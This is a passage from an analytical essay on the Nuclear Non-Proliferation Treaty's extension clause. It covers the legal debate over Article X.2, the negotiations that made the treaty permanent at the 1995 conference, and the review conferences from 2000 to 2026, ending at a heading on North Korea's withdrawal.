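The treaty requires a majority of all the parties, which is harder to get than a majority of the votes cast because an absent government counts against every option. Bunn (1994), a former American official who had worked on the NPT, calculated that with 170 parties any option would need 86 votes. If 80 percent of the parties attended, a higher share than at earlier review conferences, 86 votes would be more than 60 percent of those present. With three options competing, all of them might well fall short of a majority.

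Graham's view that the treaty would then continue indefinitely rests on three premises.

1. The clause offers the conference only ways of continuing the treaty, so the conference has no power to end it.
2. The negotiators intended this. Egypt's delegate said in February 1968 that he could accept the clause if it could not make termination possible after 25 years. The American representative, according to the record of the Senate hearings, also held that the conference could not end the treaty.
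3. Nothing indicates that the negotiators wanted a failure to decide to end the treaty, and many of them thought it dangerous to create such a possibility.

The first premise, that the conference could not terminate the treaty, has good support. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a three-volume history of the treaty, also concluded that the conference apparently had no legal right to do so. But he added that it could extend the treaty for a single fixed period with no further extension. Graham agreed, and conceded that even a one-week extension would be technically acceptable, though contrary to the spirit of the clause. A hostile majority could therefore have ended the treaty almost at once. The lack of a power to terminate mattered mainly if no option had a majority.

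The evidence about intentions is more mixed than Graham allowed. Five days after the superpowers submitted the text, the British minister Fred Mulley said he would have preferred indefinite duration, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968). He accepted the new clause because many countries wanted the treaty to be "open to termination in due course" if it was not achieving its wider purposes, including disarmament. Fisher's complaint that leaving after 25 years would depend on the majority suggests that he, too, thought a majority could release the parties. The legal scholar Georges Fischer concluded from the preparatory work that a majority could end the treaty after 25 years, although he found the text ambiguous. Graham replied that this could mean a decision to end it at some later date. That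 is possible, and it would fit Mulley's "in due course", but it largely undermines Graham's claim that the record clearly shows an intention of indefinite duration.

The third premise has the least support. If the negotiators said nothing about a deadlocked conference, we cannot infer from their silence which default they wanted. The words "extended" and "additional" suggest an initial period that runs out, since nobody needs to extend a treaty that will continue anyway. Graham's default would also let a minority that wanted an indefinite treaty get one by blocking every decision, although the clause requires a majority for that option. The treaty's purpose favours Graham, because letting a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons lapse through a procedural accident would defeat that purpose. On the wording alone, though, the case for expiry seems at least as good as his.

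### Conditions and a second conference

Governments that thought disarmament was too slow might have wanted to make the extension depend on, for example, a ban on nuclear tests. Graham argued that the conference could not impose new substantive conditions, because the parties had given it power only over the treaty's duration. A new obligation would require an amendment. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then binds only the parties that ratify it. If the conference could attach conditions under Article X.2, a simple majority could impose obligations on the nuclear powers that they could veto under Article VIII.

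This seems right for new obligations, but conditions about the treaty's own continuation are harder to exclude. Graham himself thought the conference could order an endless series of 25-year periods if the parties met every 25 years to certify that the treaty was working well. Governments could refuse to certify this because disarmament was slow. They could also bargain before they voted, which needed no legal basis. Bunn expected the non-nuclear states to use the conference in this way, and thought it gave them real leverage for the first time since they had joined.

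Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, hoped to keep that leverage. They proposed extending the treaty for perhaps two years if there was no test ban by 1995, then holding another extension conference in 1997. Bunn warned that this could backfire. Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference, so there was a strong case that a second would be illegal, and the treaty might simply end in 1997. States that feared this outcome might start planning their own weapons before then, as Kranich had argued in 1967.

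South African government lawyers reached much the same legal conclusion in December 1994. The Office of the Chief State Law Adviser's *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994) considers whether the clause could apply again at the end of a fixed period, allowing the parties another choice among the three options. The lawyers thought this interpretation too broad and concluded that a treaty extended for a single period would end automatically when that period expired, though they admitted that political will would decide which option the parties chose.

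### What "periods" means

The plural "periods" is puzzling if only one conference could extend the treaty. Bunn pointed out that two periods of 25 years, both ordered in 1995, are the same as one period of 50. The South African lawyers added that an unlimited number of periods would be the same as an indefinite extension. Bunn and the lawyers assumed the drafters had meant the three options to differ, so they concluded that something must happen between one period and the next.

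Commentators drew different lessons from the Italian amendment. On Bunn's account, the drafters kept its idea of successive periods but replaced easy individual withdrawal with a form of group withdrawal. The treaty would renew itself every 25 years unless a later conference stopped the renewal for all parties. That conference would not be a second extension conference, because the parties would have authorised all the periods in 1995.

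The South African lawyers thought that the drafters had replaced automatic extension with a conference decision. They nevertheless concluded that the parties could choose between negative renewal and positive renewal by majority vote, which they called the "negative" and "positive" mechanisms. The review conference would operate either mechanism near the end of each period. The labels go back at least to this opinion, and the idea of negative renewal goes back to Italy's 1967 proposal.

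The positive mechanism is the harder of the two to defend. Holding a majority vote to begin another period looks much like holding a second extension conference, which the lawyers had ruled out. They answered that Article X.2 already requires the parties to decide whether the treaty shall continue, and that their interpretation would be legally acceptable if all the parties agreed. Bunn's version avoids a new vote to extend, but the 1995 conference would have to give a later conference the power to halt the treaty, and the treaty's text never mentions such a power.

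The negotiations of January 1968 give some reason to doubt the assumption that Bunn and the lawyers shared. The Soviet delegation proposed the wording only days before the superpowers submitted it, and Roshchin did not think it mattered how the treaty described withdrawal after 25 years. "Period or periods" may have been a deliberate third option or only a loose way of leaving the conference some freedom.

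### Where each choice would have left the treaty in 2020

Suppose the 1995 conference had chosen one of the fixed-term options, with 25-year periods starting in March 1995. Suppose also that the treaty had 190 parties in 2020, so a majority was 96.

| Choice in 1995 | What the parties could do in 2020 | Result if they decided nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One 25-year extension | Agree on a new treaty or some other arrangement outside Article X.2 | The treaty ends |
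| 25-year periods with positive renewal | Continue it with 96 votes in favour | The treaty ends |
| 25-year periods with negative renewal | Stop it with 96 votes against | The treaty runs until 2045 |

If 95 parties had then voted for the treaty and 40 against it, with the rest absent or abstaining, positive renewal would have failed by one vote. Under negative renewal, the same votes would have left the opponents 56 short, and the treaty would have continued for another 25 years. Under the Italian amendment, with X set at 25, there would have been no vote, but the 40 opponents could have left in March 2020 by giving notice the previous September. The treaty would have continued for everyone else.

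The parties were due to hold a review conference in spring 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed it until August 2022. If the treaty had depended on positive renewal at that conference, the parties would have needed an emergency procedure to stop it from lapsing, even if no government wanted it to end. Under negative renewal, the delay would not have affected the treaty's duration.

According to the Acronym Institute, South Africa sought support before the 1995 conference for a rolling 25-year extension of the kind Bunn had proposed, but it could not unite enough of the non-aligned states behind the idea and moved to supporting indefinite extension.

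## How the 1995 conference made the treaty permanent

The NPT had 178 parties when the conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, so the required majority of all parties was 90 votes. The Western and Eastern groups, the governments most firmly committed to permanence, could supply about half of them. Selezneva (2025) puts the Western group at around 25 states and the Eastern group, whose members were loosely associated with the former Soviet Union, at about 20. The two groups worked closely together, but most of the other votes had to come from non-aligned countries.

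Accounts of the conference give several other totals, which are mostly consistent. Of the 178 parties, 175 attended. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, write that North Korea had walked out by 9 May, leaving 174 to take part in the decision on 11 May. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), the conference president refers to 175 delegations that day, apparently counting all those that had attended. Chile joined the treaty on 25 May, which is why some accounts written later that year give 179 parties.

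### Positions before the conference

Four of the five nuclear-weapon states campaigned for a permanent treaty without conditions. China said only that it hoped for a smooth extension, according to Thomas Graham in Onderco's *Oral History Interview with Thomas Graham* (2017). Graham, who had argued in 1989 that the treaty would not lapse without a decision, led the American campaign. He told Onderco that he had devised the strategy himself while most agencies were busy with other things. Under it, the United States would support only indefinite extension and would risk losing a vote rather than bargain over the treaty's duration.

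Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan ambassador, presided over the conference. In *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) see a good case for permanence, especially after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and North Korea's threat to leave the treaty. Graham also had a practical argument for countries that used nuclear technology. A power reactor runs for 40 to 60 years under inspections that depend on the NPT, so it made little sense to put the treaty's survival in doubt every decade or two.

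Many non-aligned governments feared that permanence would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever without accountability, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. A decision every 25 years would preserve some leverage over disarmament. But the critics disagreed on an alternative. Indonesia and Iran wanted rolling periods, and Nigeria preferred a single short extension. Venezuela proposed 25 years followed by another extension conference, which most Western governments thought would require an amendment. Egypt refused to back any option while Israel, which had nuclear weapons, remained outside the treaty. An Egyptian diplomat told Graham's deputy that the Americans were proposing a "Catholic marriage" and that the Egyptians were not Catholics.

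In late 1994, it was far from clear that Graham's strategy would work. In *The Politics of NPT Extension* (1994), a declassified memorandum, American intelligence analysts at the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research counted about 60 governments that firmly supported permanence. Another 20 to 25 had indicated support, and 20 more were leaning that way. About 25 were opposed or leaning against, and some 35 African states were undecided. Support seemed to be growing for a single 25-year extension. The analysts thought Washington might have to choose between a narrow majority for permanence and near-consensus on a fixed term.

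By 10 April 1995 the analysts' estimate had risen to about 92 votes, just over the legal majority. But the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research's *The NPT Extension Conference* (1995) warned that non-aligned supporters might still defect and that success was "by no means assured". It also reported that support had grown by some 30 votes since January. But according to the analysts' November figures, 80 to 85 governments had already indicated support, so part of this growth may reflect a change in how the analysts classified wavering governments.

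The nuclear powers had meanwhile made some concessions on a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the non-aligned states had demanded at every review conference. The United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years without having to claim that its supreme interests were in danger. Britain and France stopped asking to test in exceptional circumstances. The American demand would have been awkward to defend while Washington was asking other governments to accept a permanent NPT.

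South Africa had unusual influence because it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and because Nelson Mandela was its president. Graham arranged for Colin Powell, the retired American general, to write to Mandela, but never learned whether the letter had any effect. In about January 1995, he recalled, the South African ambassador told him that the government would support making the treaty permanent, after a long debate within the African National Congress, the ruling party. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki had made the final decision. South Africa wanted the extension to unite richer and poorer countries, and would ask the United States to agree to measures that helped do this.

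The shift was probably less straightforward than Graham's account suggests. The American analysts believed that South Africa had favoured permanence all along, yet they recorded that it returned to the idea of rolling periods on 10 March as a compromise for its neighbours. South Africa may have kept that option in reserve until it knew whether others would accept permanence.

### Three weeks of counting

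In the general debate, 116 governments gave their views. Rauf and Johnson count about 80 in favour of indefinite extension in some form, ten against it (seven of them Arab) and seven in favour of other proposals. The other 19 were uncommitted, and some parties had not spoken. Dhanapala sounded out the silent delegations and concluded that a majority supported indefinite extension. He also found that many of its supporters wanted more progress on disarmament and that most governments preferred to avoid a vote.

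South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, offered a way to satisfy these wishes. He announced that his country would support permanence, and he proposed a stronger review process and a set of principles to serve as a "yardstick" for how well the parties kept their promises. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), an oral history with diplomats who had been there, found that Western delegations had spent their preparations on lobbying and voting procedure and had not worked out a package that might win over opponents.

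The parties had not settled the voting procedure when the conference began. They had accepted a non-aligned proposal to vote on all the drafts simultaneously, which prevented an early vote on permanence alone, but they could not agree whether the ballot should be open or secret. American analysts thought an open ballot would help hold their supporters together. A secret ballot would let a government promise Washington its vote and then cast it differently. According to Dhanapala and Rydell, even some supporters of permanence wanted secrecy, as an assertion of their independence. The secretariat prepared for both kinds of ballot, and the dispute was still unresolved when the conference ended.

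In the second week Dhanapala brought together a group of countries to negotiate from a South African draft. The group grew to 25 members, including the nuclear powers and the leading non-aligned states. They sent their most senior diplomats, leaving the committee that was supposed to review disarmament without them. Group coordinators reported back to other delegations, but Onderco and Nuti conclude that most states had no say in the drafting. Dhanapala put off the wording on extension until the group had nearly finished the principles and the review process.

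Many heads of delegation were in Indonesia that week for a non-aligned meeting at Bandung from 25 to 27 April. Graham considered a common non-aligned position the one thing the United States could not beat. Indonesia, which chaired the movement, sought one, but South Africa and Benin refused. Graham said France had "delivered" Benin, then added that its ambassador had shown real courage. Because the meeting did not agree on a common position, each non-aligned government was free to decide for itself. Rauf and Johnson think a rolling extension might have attracted wider support if the movement's leaders had agreed on it months earlier.

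Meanwhile, Canada was collecting signatures for a one-sentence decision, supplied by Britain, to extend the treaty indefinitely. A Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, had suggested in March that supporters find a way to show their numbers. Canada had already drawn up a list of 74 governments to lobby, of which 28 were undecided, 19 leaned against permanence and 27 leaned towards it. It opened the text for signature on 19 April, and the deadline for proposals was 5 May. The table compares the signatures with the earlier counts.

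| Date | Support for permanence | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 1994 | About 60 firm, 20 to 25 more indicated | American intelligence estimate |
| 10 April 1995 | About 92 | American intelligence estimate |
| General debate, from 17 April | About 80 | Speakers, out of 116 |
| 1 May | 65 | Signatures on Canada's draft |
| 4 May | 90 | Signatures, now a legal majority |
| 5 May | 103 | Signatures when Canada presented the draft |
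| 11 May | 111 | Signatures on the day of the decision |

The signatures came in more slowly than the estimates suggested, partly because some supporters held back. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland and some non-aligned states feared that an early majority would force the extension through before the talks on principles and reviews had finished. By delaying, they kept some pressure on the nuclear powers to negotiate. The list gave Washington much of what it had wanted from an open ballot, since more than half the parties had now publicly committed themselves to the extension.

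Two other drafts met the deadline. Mexico proposed indefinite extension with several disarmament measures attached, and sought no co-sponsors. Indonesia and ten other states, among them Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and North Korea, proposed rolling periods of 25 years, and three more joined later. According to Rauf and Johnson, this draft provided for negative renewal. Dhanapala and Rydell mention only a review and extension conference at the end of each period. Malaysia's delegate later said that the proposal would in effect have made the treaty indefinite while giving the parties a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers' record. His description fits negative renewal better.

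Graham did not think Mexico's draft was a serious effort. Dhanapala took it more seriously, because it appealed to many governments that had signed Canada's bare text, and he thought the result of a vote was uncertain. If each party could have chosen only one draft, and 22 of Canada's eventual 111 sponsors had preferred Mexico's, Canada's would have had 89 votes from its sponsors, one too few. Permanence could then have failed because the majority that wanted it had split its votes between two drafts.

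### Adoption without a vote

Dhanapala presented his own draft on extension on Monday 8 May. By then, Ali Alatas, the Indonesian foreign minister, had proposed linking the principles more explicitly to the review process. The result was three parallel decisions that referred to one another.

The next day 14 Arab states submitted a resolution that singled out Israel for staying outside the treaty and for operating nuclear facilities without international inspection. The United States refused to accept a text that named Israel. Egypt and Syria could not stop the extension, but they could object to adopting it without a vote.

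Graham described the last negotiation, held in the basement of the UN building. The Arab side wanted the text to name the Middle Eastern states that had not joined the treaty, which were then Israel, Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Ambassadors from the last three then arrived and said they did not want to be named either. Egypt's representative agreed to let a text without names pass but refused to sponsor it. Dhanapala suggested that the treaty's depositaries, the three governments that keep its official documents, might sponsor it instead. Graham reached the British and Russian ambassadors by telephone at a restaurant, and both governments had agreed by the next morning.

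Iran then objected to the resolution's support for the Middle East peace process, which delayed the meeting of 11 May by two hours, to 12:10 p.m. Dhanapala described the three rival drafts, whose sponsors had agreed not to press them, and his own three decisions. He stated that a majority existed for the purposes of Article X.2 and that a vote was therefore unnecessary. He asked for objections, heard none, and declared all three decisions adopted. The conference then waived its 24-hour rule and adopted the Middle East resolution, with an amendment to the disputed passage, also without a vote.

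Dhanapala's wording allowed opponents to let the decision pass without endorsing permanence. They only had to refrain from disputing that most parties wanted it, and the 111 signatures Canada had collected were good evidence that most did. Article X.2 requires a majority of the parties but does not mention a ballot, so the procedure seems to have satisfied it.

The speeches that followed showed how much disagreement remained. China's delegate called the decision unanimous, while Malaysia's denied that it had consensus. Syria said it could not agree to an extension unless Israel joined the treaty. Egypt said it could not support making the treaty permanent in these circumstances, and Nigeria recorded its dissent. Jordan still considered extending the treaty for rolling periods the best solution but deferred to the majority.

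On the evening of 12 May the conference closed without a final declaration on how the treaty had worked. Dhanapala and Rydell mainly blame a lack of time and the focus on extension. Rauf and Johnson also report that Britain and France saw little need to compromise on disarmament once the treaty was permanent, and that some non-aligned governments felt they had already been pushed too far.

### What the four texts contain

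Decision 1, on strengthening the review process, kept review conferences on a five-year cycle. A preparatory committee meets for ten working days in each of the three years before a conference, and a fourth time if necessary. Earlier preparatory meetings had dealt mainly with procedure, but the new ones were also to make recommendations and discuss how to carry out the treaty. Review conferences were to look forward as well as back. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, compared the new schedule to visiting the dentist four years out of every five. The new meetings cannot end the treaty or compel anyone to disarm.

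*Decision 2* contains 20 principles and objectives. The disarmament section has a programme of action with three parts:

- finishing negotiations on a test ban treaty "no later than 1996", with the nuclear powers exercising "utmost restraint" until it enters into force;
- starting immediate negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and concluding them early;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

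The test ban is the only disarmament measure in Decision 2 with a deadline. The drafters used softer language elsewhere, saying that new nuclear-weapon-free zones by 2000 "would be welcome" and that guarantees against nuclear attack "could" take the form of a legally binding agreement. Decision 2 also makes demands of countries without nuclear weapons. For example, suppliers should require a country to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities before they agree to new sales of nuclear material or specialised equipment.

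In the long preamble to *Decision 3*, the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference emphasises the other two decisions. In the single operative sentence, it decides that, because "a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty shall continue in force indefinitely.

The *Resolution on the Middle East* calls on all states in the region "without exception" to join the NPT and open their nuclear facilities to inspection. It asks them to take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all parties to the treaty, especially the nuclear powers, to do their utmost to help. It sets no deadline and does not mention Israel by name.

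### Which parts are binding

The usual view is that Decision 3 is legally binding and the first two decisions are politically binding. A government that ignores a politically binding promise may lose trust and support, but it does not break the law. As Graham had argued in 1989, a majority could decide how long the treaty would last but could not create new obligations. The Middle East resolution is likewise an appeal, and Israel, which was outside the treaty, had not agreed to it.

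Iran disputed this separation on the day of the decision. Its delegate called the first two decisions "part and parcel" of the third and described the result as a "conditional indefinite extension". He had some grounds for this, since delegates had negotiated the texts together, the preamble of Decision 3 links them, and several governments would not have stayed silent without the package. The Acronym Institute reports another common argument, that permanence depended on the first two decisions because the conference had adopted them first.

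The argument from the order in which the decisions were adopted is weak. Rauf and Johnson write that the conference adopted each decision separately, and Graham remembered it that way too, but according to the verbatim record Dhanapala put all three forward in a single motion. The wording of Decision 3 also counts against Iran, since the only reason it gives for making the treaty permanent is that a majority existed. Onderco and Nuti found that the nuclear powers' main concern in the drafting was to avoid any appearance that the extension was conditional.

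The package also lacks two things a real condition would have needed: a way to determine whether the nuclear powers had met it, and a rule for what would happen if they had not. If the negotiators had missed the 1996 deadline for the test ban, nothing in the texts would have shortened the NPT's term or required a new vote on it.

Rauf and Johnson are not entirely consistent about which of the conference's three decisions are legally binding. At one point they write that the conference adopted all three under Article X.2 and so made them binding on every party, but they later classify the first two as political. They also suggest that political commitments can become binding under customary international law. That can happen if states follow a commitment consistently and come to accept it as law, but adopting it at a conference is not enough.

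The political connection between the decisions still mattered, and Dhanapala rejected attempts to use the legal distinction to belittle the first two. He and Rydell warn that if the nuclear powers neglected their promises, dissatisfied parties could leave under the treaty's withdrawal clause, even if they did not want to build weapons. After 1995 that clause was the only way to leave the treaty without anyone else's consent.

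### Why permanence won

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that American power explains the treaty's indefinite extension. With the Soviet Union gone, governments could no longer resist Washington by threatening to side with its rival. The United States sent 58 delegates, led by Vice President Al Gore, up from 25 in 1985. Craig and colleagues regard the rest of the package mainly as a way for the losing side to save face.

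There is good evidence that delegations were pressured to support permanence. Graham told Onderco that the United States had tried to have two troublesome ambassadors removed from their delegations. Venezuela replaced Adolfo Taylhardat and then supported the American position. The White House also lobbied hard against Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, whose government agreed to move him after the conference. Iran's delegate complained that the nuclear powers had sought support for permanence "by any means possible".

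By 11 May, 111 of the 178 parties had sponsored a text that simply made the treaty permanent, so Craig and colleagues go too far when they write that the Americans outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states. Some sponsors may have signed reluctantly, but Rauf and Johnson found that most states had concluded for their own reasons that their security required permanence or something close to it. They add that heavy lobbying irritated governments that already agreed. Rauf had served on the Canadian delegation, so he had some reason to prefer this explanation.

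The Americans also had little success with their most determined opponents. In a letter that Graham took to Indonesia, President Clinton agreed for the first time to support a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia. Graham had instructions to hand the letter to Indonesia's president or foreign minister, but could see neither. Egypt and Mexico did not change their positions either.

The campaign probably did more to win votes from less committed governments and to get them to New York. Barely half the parties had attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, according to Onderco and Nuti. At that level of attendance, even a unanimous conference might have struggled to reach a legal majority. European governments responded by trying harder to persuade others to attend.

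South Africa's contribution is clearest in the conference's adoption of the extension without a vote. Canada had a majority for its draft by 4 May and could probably have won a vote, though perhaps a close and bitter one. Of the 174 parties that took part on 11 May, 63 had not signed the draft. Rauf and Johnson estimate that the principles and the stronger reviews persuaded perhaps a third of all states to accept permanence without a vote, which is close to the number that had not signed. South Africa also helped build the majority by breaking non-aligned unity at Bandung and giving hesitant supporters something to wait for.

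The package was worth negotiating because many governments feared a narrow win. The American analysts had warned in November that a slim majority might damage confidence in the treaty and lead some parties to withdraw, though by April they no longer expected mass withdrawals. Graham said he would have been content to win by one vote. Dhanapala wanted to avoid any public division, and the Americans went along with him, which gave Egypt leverage. Onderco and Nuti conclude that the treaty would have become permanent even without the Middle East resolution, and that Egypt obtained the resolution by threatening to call for a vote.

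The nuclear powers conceded little in return. Dhanapala and Rydell describe the powers' approach before the conference as a "lowest cost strategy", and Graham could not remember anything in the principles that caused the United States serious difficulty. He had wanted a test ban anyway. Earlier progress on the test ban may have won more votes for permanence than anything in Decision 2, since the American analysts had thought in November that such progress was arguably the best way to widen support.

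Malaysia's delegate said a secret ballot would have produced a different result. For Canada's draft to fail, at least 22 of its 111 sponsors would have had to abandon it in private, with no other government taking their place. That is a large number, but some sponsors had signed under pressure, and only a secret ballot could have shown how many.

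## What permanence changed after 1995

Critics of the 1995 decision argue that the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their only leverage over the nuclear powers. Some of the people who helped bring about the extension partly agree. Jean du Preez, who helped write the South African proposals, concedes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that permanence eroded the leverage Article X had provided.

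### The leverage argument

The nuclear powers wanted the treaty to last because it kept other countries from building the bomb. Extending it required the votes of a majority of the parties, nearly all of which had no nuclear weapons. Those parties could ask for disarmament in return for their votes, and if the treaty had been extended for successive fixed periods, they could have asked again each time a period ended. Once the treaty was permanent, the nuclear powers no longer had to offer anything to keep it.

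Events around the conference fit this account quite well. The concessions on the test ban came before the decision. China and France had just promised "utmost restraint" when China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference closed. In June France announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out six tests by the following January.

It is doubtful that the non-nuclear states could credibly threaten to end the treaty, since it protects them mainly from one another. If it had lapsed, the United States would still have had thousands of warheads, while many other countries would have had to start worrying about their neighbours. Suppose a government values the treaty at 10 and a disarmament concession at 3. Let *q* be the chance that, if it threatens to let the treaty lapse, the nuclear powers refuse and the treaty ends. The threat is worth making only if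 3(1 − *q*) > 10*q*, or *q* < 0.23. If the treaty is worth 30 to that government, *q* must be below 0.09, so the more a government values the treaty, the less risk it can take.

South Africa reasoned in much this way. Du Preez describes a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April 1995 at which the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki replied that the treaty was too important to risk in that way. A country that takes this view can still bargain over a shorter extension, but it cannot easily threaten to refuse any extension at all.

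Defenders of permanence reply that countries give up the nuclear option, and suppliers sell them reactors, because they expect the treaty to last. Since 1995 the number of parties has risen from 178 to 191 by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But no party completed a withdrawal during the first 25 years either, so this record does not show that permanence kept countries in the treaty.

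The evidence from nuclear trade is also mixed. The Arms Control Association notes that many suppliers ignored the 1995 principle of requiring full inspections before new sales after the United States moved in 2005 to open nuclear trade with India, which has never joined the NPT. Permanence has not stopped governments from reconsidering nuclear weapons either. WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026) reports that the president of the 2026 review conference, Do Hung Viet, was concerned that people were openly discussing whether new countries might acquire them.

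### What became of the 1995 promises

Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, and it opened for signature in September 1996, more than a year after the nuclear powers had secured the NPT's indefinite extension. It has never entered into force, because all 44 countries listed in its annex must ratify it first. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) lists nine whose ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

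The ban has nevertheless had some effect. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced a test explosion since 1996, although the United States accuses China of a small one in 2020, which China denies. Rauf, a former Canadian delegate who helped draft the 1995 review process, also mentions reports that the United States might stop funding the test ban's monitoring organisation.

The talks on nuclear material for weapons were supposed to begin immediately but have hardly happened. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, set up a committee for them in 1998 that met for only a few weeks. Pakistan has been the main objector since 2009. Rauf reports that the United States plans to produce highly enriched uranium again by 2030 and that China resumed separating plutonium in 2026. Both materials have uses other than bombs, but producing them will make a ban harder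 to negotiate and verify.

Declassified figures show that the US stockpile halved in the six years before the extension, from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,904 in 1995. It then fell more slowly, by about two-thirds over 28 years, reaching 5,113 in 2009 and 3,748 in 2023. The end of the Cold War explains the early cuts at least as well as the approaching vote does. The later cuts show that a nuclear power can reduce its arsenal considerably without such a vote, although the United States no longer wanted many of the weapons it cut.

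The trend has since reversed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads or more in 2025, up from a few hundred in the 1990s. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile, and France announced an increase in March 2026. The reversal came so long after 1995 that the loss of a renewal vote is hard to see as the main cause. Rivalry among the nuclear powers is a more obvious explanation, though a renewal vote might have made the reversal harder for them.

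The Middle East resolution produced a quick but partial result. Of the four states in the region that were outside the treaty in May 1995, the United Arab Emirates, Djibouti and Oman had joined by early 1997, but Israel has not. The 2010 review conference called for a regional meeting in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but the meeting never took place. In 2018 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to convene one by 2019, in a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials Related to the Proposal to Establish a Zone Free of Weapons* (2026). Rauf counts six sessions through 2025, none of which Israel attended. Egypt's delegate, quoted in a United Nations transcript, said that the resolution had been the basis for extending the treaty and that 30 years later nobody had implemented it.

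The Arab governments have perhaps the strongest complaint about lost leverage, because they accepted the resolution in return for letting the extension pass without a vote. But a renewal vote would have given them only indirect influence over Israel, through the United States. The same limit applies to the test ban, which needs ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan, and to the talks that Pakistan has blocked. These three countries never joined the NPT, so its parties could not use renewal to bargain with them.

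### Review conferences from 2000 to 2026

The 1995 package was supposed to replace the periodic decision with stronger reviews, but the nuclear powers soon resisted using the reviews in that way. The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) describes how the 1998 preparatory meeting broke down, ostensibly because the United States and Egypt disagreed about the status of the Middle East resolution. The institute thought that the nuclear powers regretted agreeing to so much in 1995 and opposed any mechanism that others might use to press them on disarmament.

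Yet in 2000 the nuclear powers accepted more than they had in 1995, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Du Preez credits the New Agenda Coalition, a group of mostly middle-sized countries that included South Africa, Brazil and Ireland. The coalition had broad support from non-aligned states and negotiated privately with the nuclear powers, with a Norwegian diplomat as moderator. The non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to end the treaty, but the American delegation wanted an agreement. But the promise had no deadline, and the next American administration declined to reaffirm much of what the conference had agreed.

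| Conference | Agreed outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13 practical steps on disarmament | None that prevented agreement |
| 2005 | None | The agenda, and American reluctance to reaffirm the promises of 2000 |
| 2010 | An action plan, with 22 actions on disarmament | None that prevented agreement |
| 2015 | None | American objections to a planned conference on the Middle East zone |
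| 2022 | None | Russian objections to text on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied |
| 2026 | None | A paragraph about Iran |

Two of the six conferences in the table reached agreement. Of the four held before 1995, those in 1975 and 1985 reached agreement and those in 1980 and 1990 did not. With so few cases, the fall from a half to a third cannot show that permanence weakened the reviews. The consensus rule is a more direct cause of failure, since it allows one determined government to block an agreed document whether or not the treaty has an end date.

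Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Rauf considers the dispute over Iran only the trigger in 2026, because the nuclear powers had already removed most of the disarmament commitments from the draft. They can both be right, since without the regional dispute the conference might have agreed on a document, but one that committed the nuclear powers to little.

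### New York, 2026

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May, two months after the United States and Israel began a second round of attacks on Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so that no state would formally block it.

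The draft had already shrunk from 13 pages to eight. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, though they disagreed about much else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession among the passages that disappeared or became weaker. Rauf found that a late draft only "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, where earlier versions had reaffirmed them. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes the text more favorably, writing that the final document would have reaffirmed support for those decisions.

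Many delegates returned to the 1995 bargain. South Africa (2026) said that the parties had extended the treaty so that they could work in good faith towards disarmament, and that the old commitments remained valid until the nuclear powers fulfilled them. It also told the conference that the extension did not give those powers a right to keep their weapons forever. Malaysia, which had backed extending the treaty for rolling periods in 1995, thought the nuclear powers were trying to normalise indefinite possession. The American delegation said in its closing statement that the treaty's name mentions non-proliferation and not disarmament, which is true, but Article VI commits the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith.

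The Netherlands and several other countries also proposed cutting the number of preparatory meetings before the next conference from three to two. Rauf saw this as a quiet attempt to rewrite the 1995 decision and reduce the time available for questioning the nuclear powers. The proposal failed. The parties will meet again in 2031.

### How North Korea left

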